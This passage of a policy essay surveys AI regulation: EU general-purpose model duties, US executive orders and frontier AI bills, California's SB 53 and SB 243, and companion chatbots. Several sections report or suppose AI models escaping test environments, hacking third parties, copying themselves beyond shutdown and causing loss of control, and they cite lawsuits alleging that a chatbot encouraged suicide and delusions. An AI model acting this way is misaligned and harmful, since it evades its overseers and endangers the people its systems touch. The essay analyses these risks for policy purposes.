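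Both laws show that a regulator can reach a common supplier without taking over supervision of all its customers. However, they mainly aim to keep services running and secure, and a model could be always available and still give bad pension advice. They also protect only finance, so the clinic and the benefits office would benefit only by luck from improvements that financial supervisors demanded.

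### The EU's duties on model developers

The EU AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, however customers use the models. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties.

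The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could spread widely through the economy or society. The developer must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

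Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of text) it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would need about 1.1 × 10^25 and exceed it.

A model just below the training-compute threshold might behave almost identically to one just above it. A developer could also stay below the threshold by finding a more efficient training method, and its model might be just as dangerous. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. The threshold is still useful because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before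 anyone knows how customers will use the model.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet the duties. For systemic risk, it concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that refuses to sign still has the legal duties and has to find another way to show that it complies.

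The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

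Under these rules, the Irish bank in the earlier example gets some information about the model behind its software, but no independent certificate. The developer does not have to test how the model assesses Irish loan applicants, so the bank and its supervisor still have to do that work.

### Government access in the United States

On 1 June 2026, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly imposed no licensing requirement.

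The government soon had more influence than a voluntary framework would give it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result de facto licensing. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information. A developer therefore cannot easily tell what its model must do to pass, and a hospital that wants to use the model cannot tell what the government tested.

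The White House has also obtained promises about audits from six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), which signed an accord in September. By 31 December they are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027.

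The accord is voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Hiring an auditor is much easier than giving one enough access to find a serious fault. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues had judged the two most demanding levels of audit not yet feasible, so auditors may have to rely heavily in their early reports on what the companies choose to show them.

### Three bills and a California law

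In early December 2026, Congress had three main bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would check the model | Condition for release |
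|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with power to block release |

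Like the Maltese design, the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on outside checkers under a technology regulator. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had a Commerce Department official license and oversee these checkers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). But the Maltese regulator certifies a system for named purposes and leaves another authority to decide whether to permit the activity. Under the MONITOR Act, the new regulator would control the release of the model itself, before anyone knew all its uses.

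Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI, could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could halt a model in an emergency almost at once.

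The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer proposal is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Maloy, its one Republican backer, supports "an outside set of eyes", and Jacobs described the proposal as a minimum on which states could build (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Earlier proposals would have restricted states instead. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws. The draft also included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

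California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

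California does not require government approval or an independent audit, so the law depends largely on what developers disclose. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that withheld a report for 30 days could have faced a $30 million penalty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. This seems right, because a developer that writes a safety plan for California can easily show the same plan to other governments.

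### Risks outside any sector

Some dangers arise before a model has any customers. In July 2026, two members of the House of Representatives proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the hack as an "unprecedented" cyber incident. Jacobs has since complained of companies whose "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

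Suppose a new model escapes a test environment in its developer's own laboratory and steals passwords from a company that manages hospital records. The health regulator can ask the hospitals how they protect their data, but it has no authority over the laboratory. Nobody was using the model to lend money, treat a patient or pay a benefit, so perhaps no lead authority could have required a check on the test.

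Hacking is already a crime, whatever tool is used, but prosecutors usually have to show that a person meant to break in. If the laboratory's staff did not intend the attack, the criminal law may not reach them, just as no one may be at fault under a test of intention when a credit model discriminates. The SAFE AI Act would address this gap by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

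Liability comes after the damage, so the developer also needs duties during testing. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Malta's technical administrator must likewise be able to halt a system. A shutdown capability would help only if the developer noticed the problem in time and the model had not already copied itself elsewhere.

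The worst case would be loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. A bank or hospital regulator could not prevent this by setting conditions for the institutions it oversees. Someone would have to check how the developer contains and monitors the model while it is still in the laboratory.

Governments could treat the training of very powerful models as an activity and give it a lead authority, as they do for nuclear power stations. This would fit the wording of the activity-based argument, but the law would still need a technical test, such as a computing threshold, to determine which developers it covered.

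### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot talks to its user like a friend or partner, often for months. The FDA's rules on medical devices could apply if a company advertised one as a treatment for depression, but may not if it sold the same conversations as companionship. Consumer, health and child protection authorities each have a partial interest in these chatbots, but none is clearly in charge.

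The gap matters for general-purpose chatbots too, because people confide in them even when the developer sells them for work and study. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on common policies.

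The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. The suits show that general law can apply to a product with no sector regulator, since the ban on misleading customers about safety covers chatbots as well as toys. But the states are acting after the alleged harm, and each case may take years.

California has instead written rules for the activity. Its Senate Bill 243, also in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If users could reasonably think they were talking to a person, the company must tell them they are not. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are children to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. No authority has to approve the chatbot before release.

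Some of these protections belong with the company that runs the chatbot, because it decides how to check ages, how long to store conversations and whether the chatbot plays a romantic character. The model's developer is better placed to handle others. If a model tends to agree with a suicidal user that life is hopeless, 200 companies using it could each add a filter, but some would do it badly. The developer could correct the tendency once for all of them, though each company would still need to test that the correction worked with the instructions it gives the model.

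### Regulating use and building resilience

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay makes a good objection to relying on developers to prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the sender wants to advertise shoes or steal a password. Making the model refuse such requests frustrates honest customers, and a criminal can get around the refusal by describing the task differently. An email filter or a bank's check on unusual payments can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

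In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly, at the pace that people and organisations change. They want institutions to reform, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This weakens any plan that depends on controlling a few companies, because a careful American developer cannot add safeguards to a model that someone else has already released for anyone to download. A hospital with secure systems and working backups is better protected whichever model an attacker uses.

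Kapoor and colleagues' argument does not rule out duties on developers. They favour a broad range of defences, including alignment (making a model behave as people intend). They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, a practice the SAFE AI Act would let the government restrict. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, and the team concluded that agents could not yet do open-ended research. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which is sensible because new models could soon change the result.

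Building resilience would require thousands of hospitals, schools and small firms to spend money, and those with the least would probably be the last to finish. It would also do little for a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot. Relying on every customer to guard against a fault is wasteful when the developer can fix it once.

A law can still treat development and use separately. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan proposed this in a June 2026 draft. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but let them keep laws on its use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California could probably have kept its rules for companion chatbots, while much of its frontier AI law would have been at risk.
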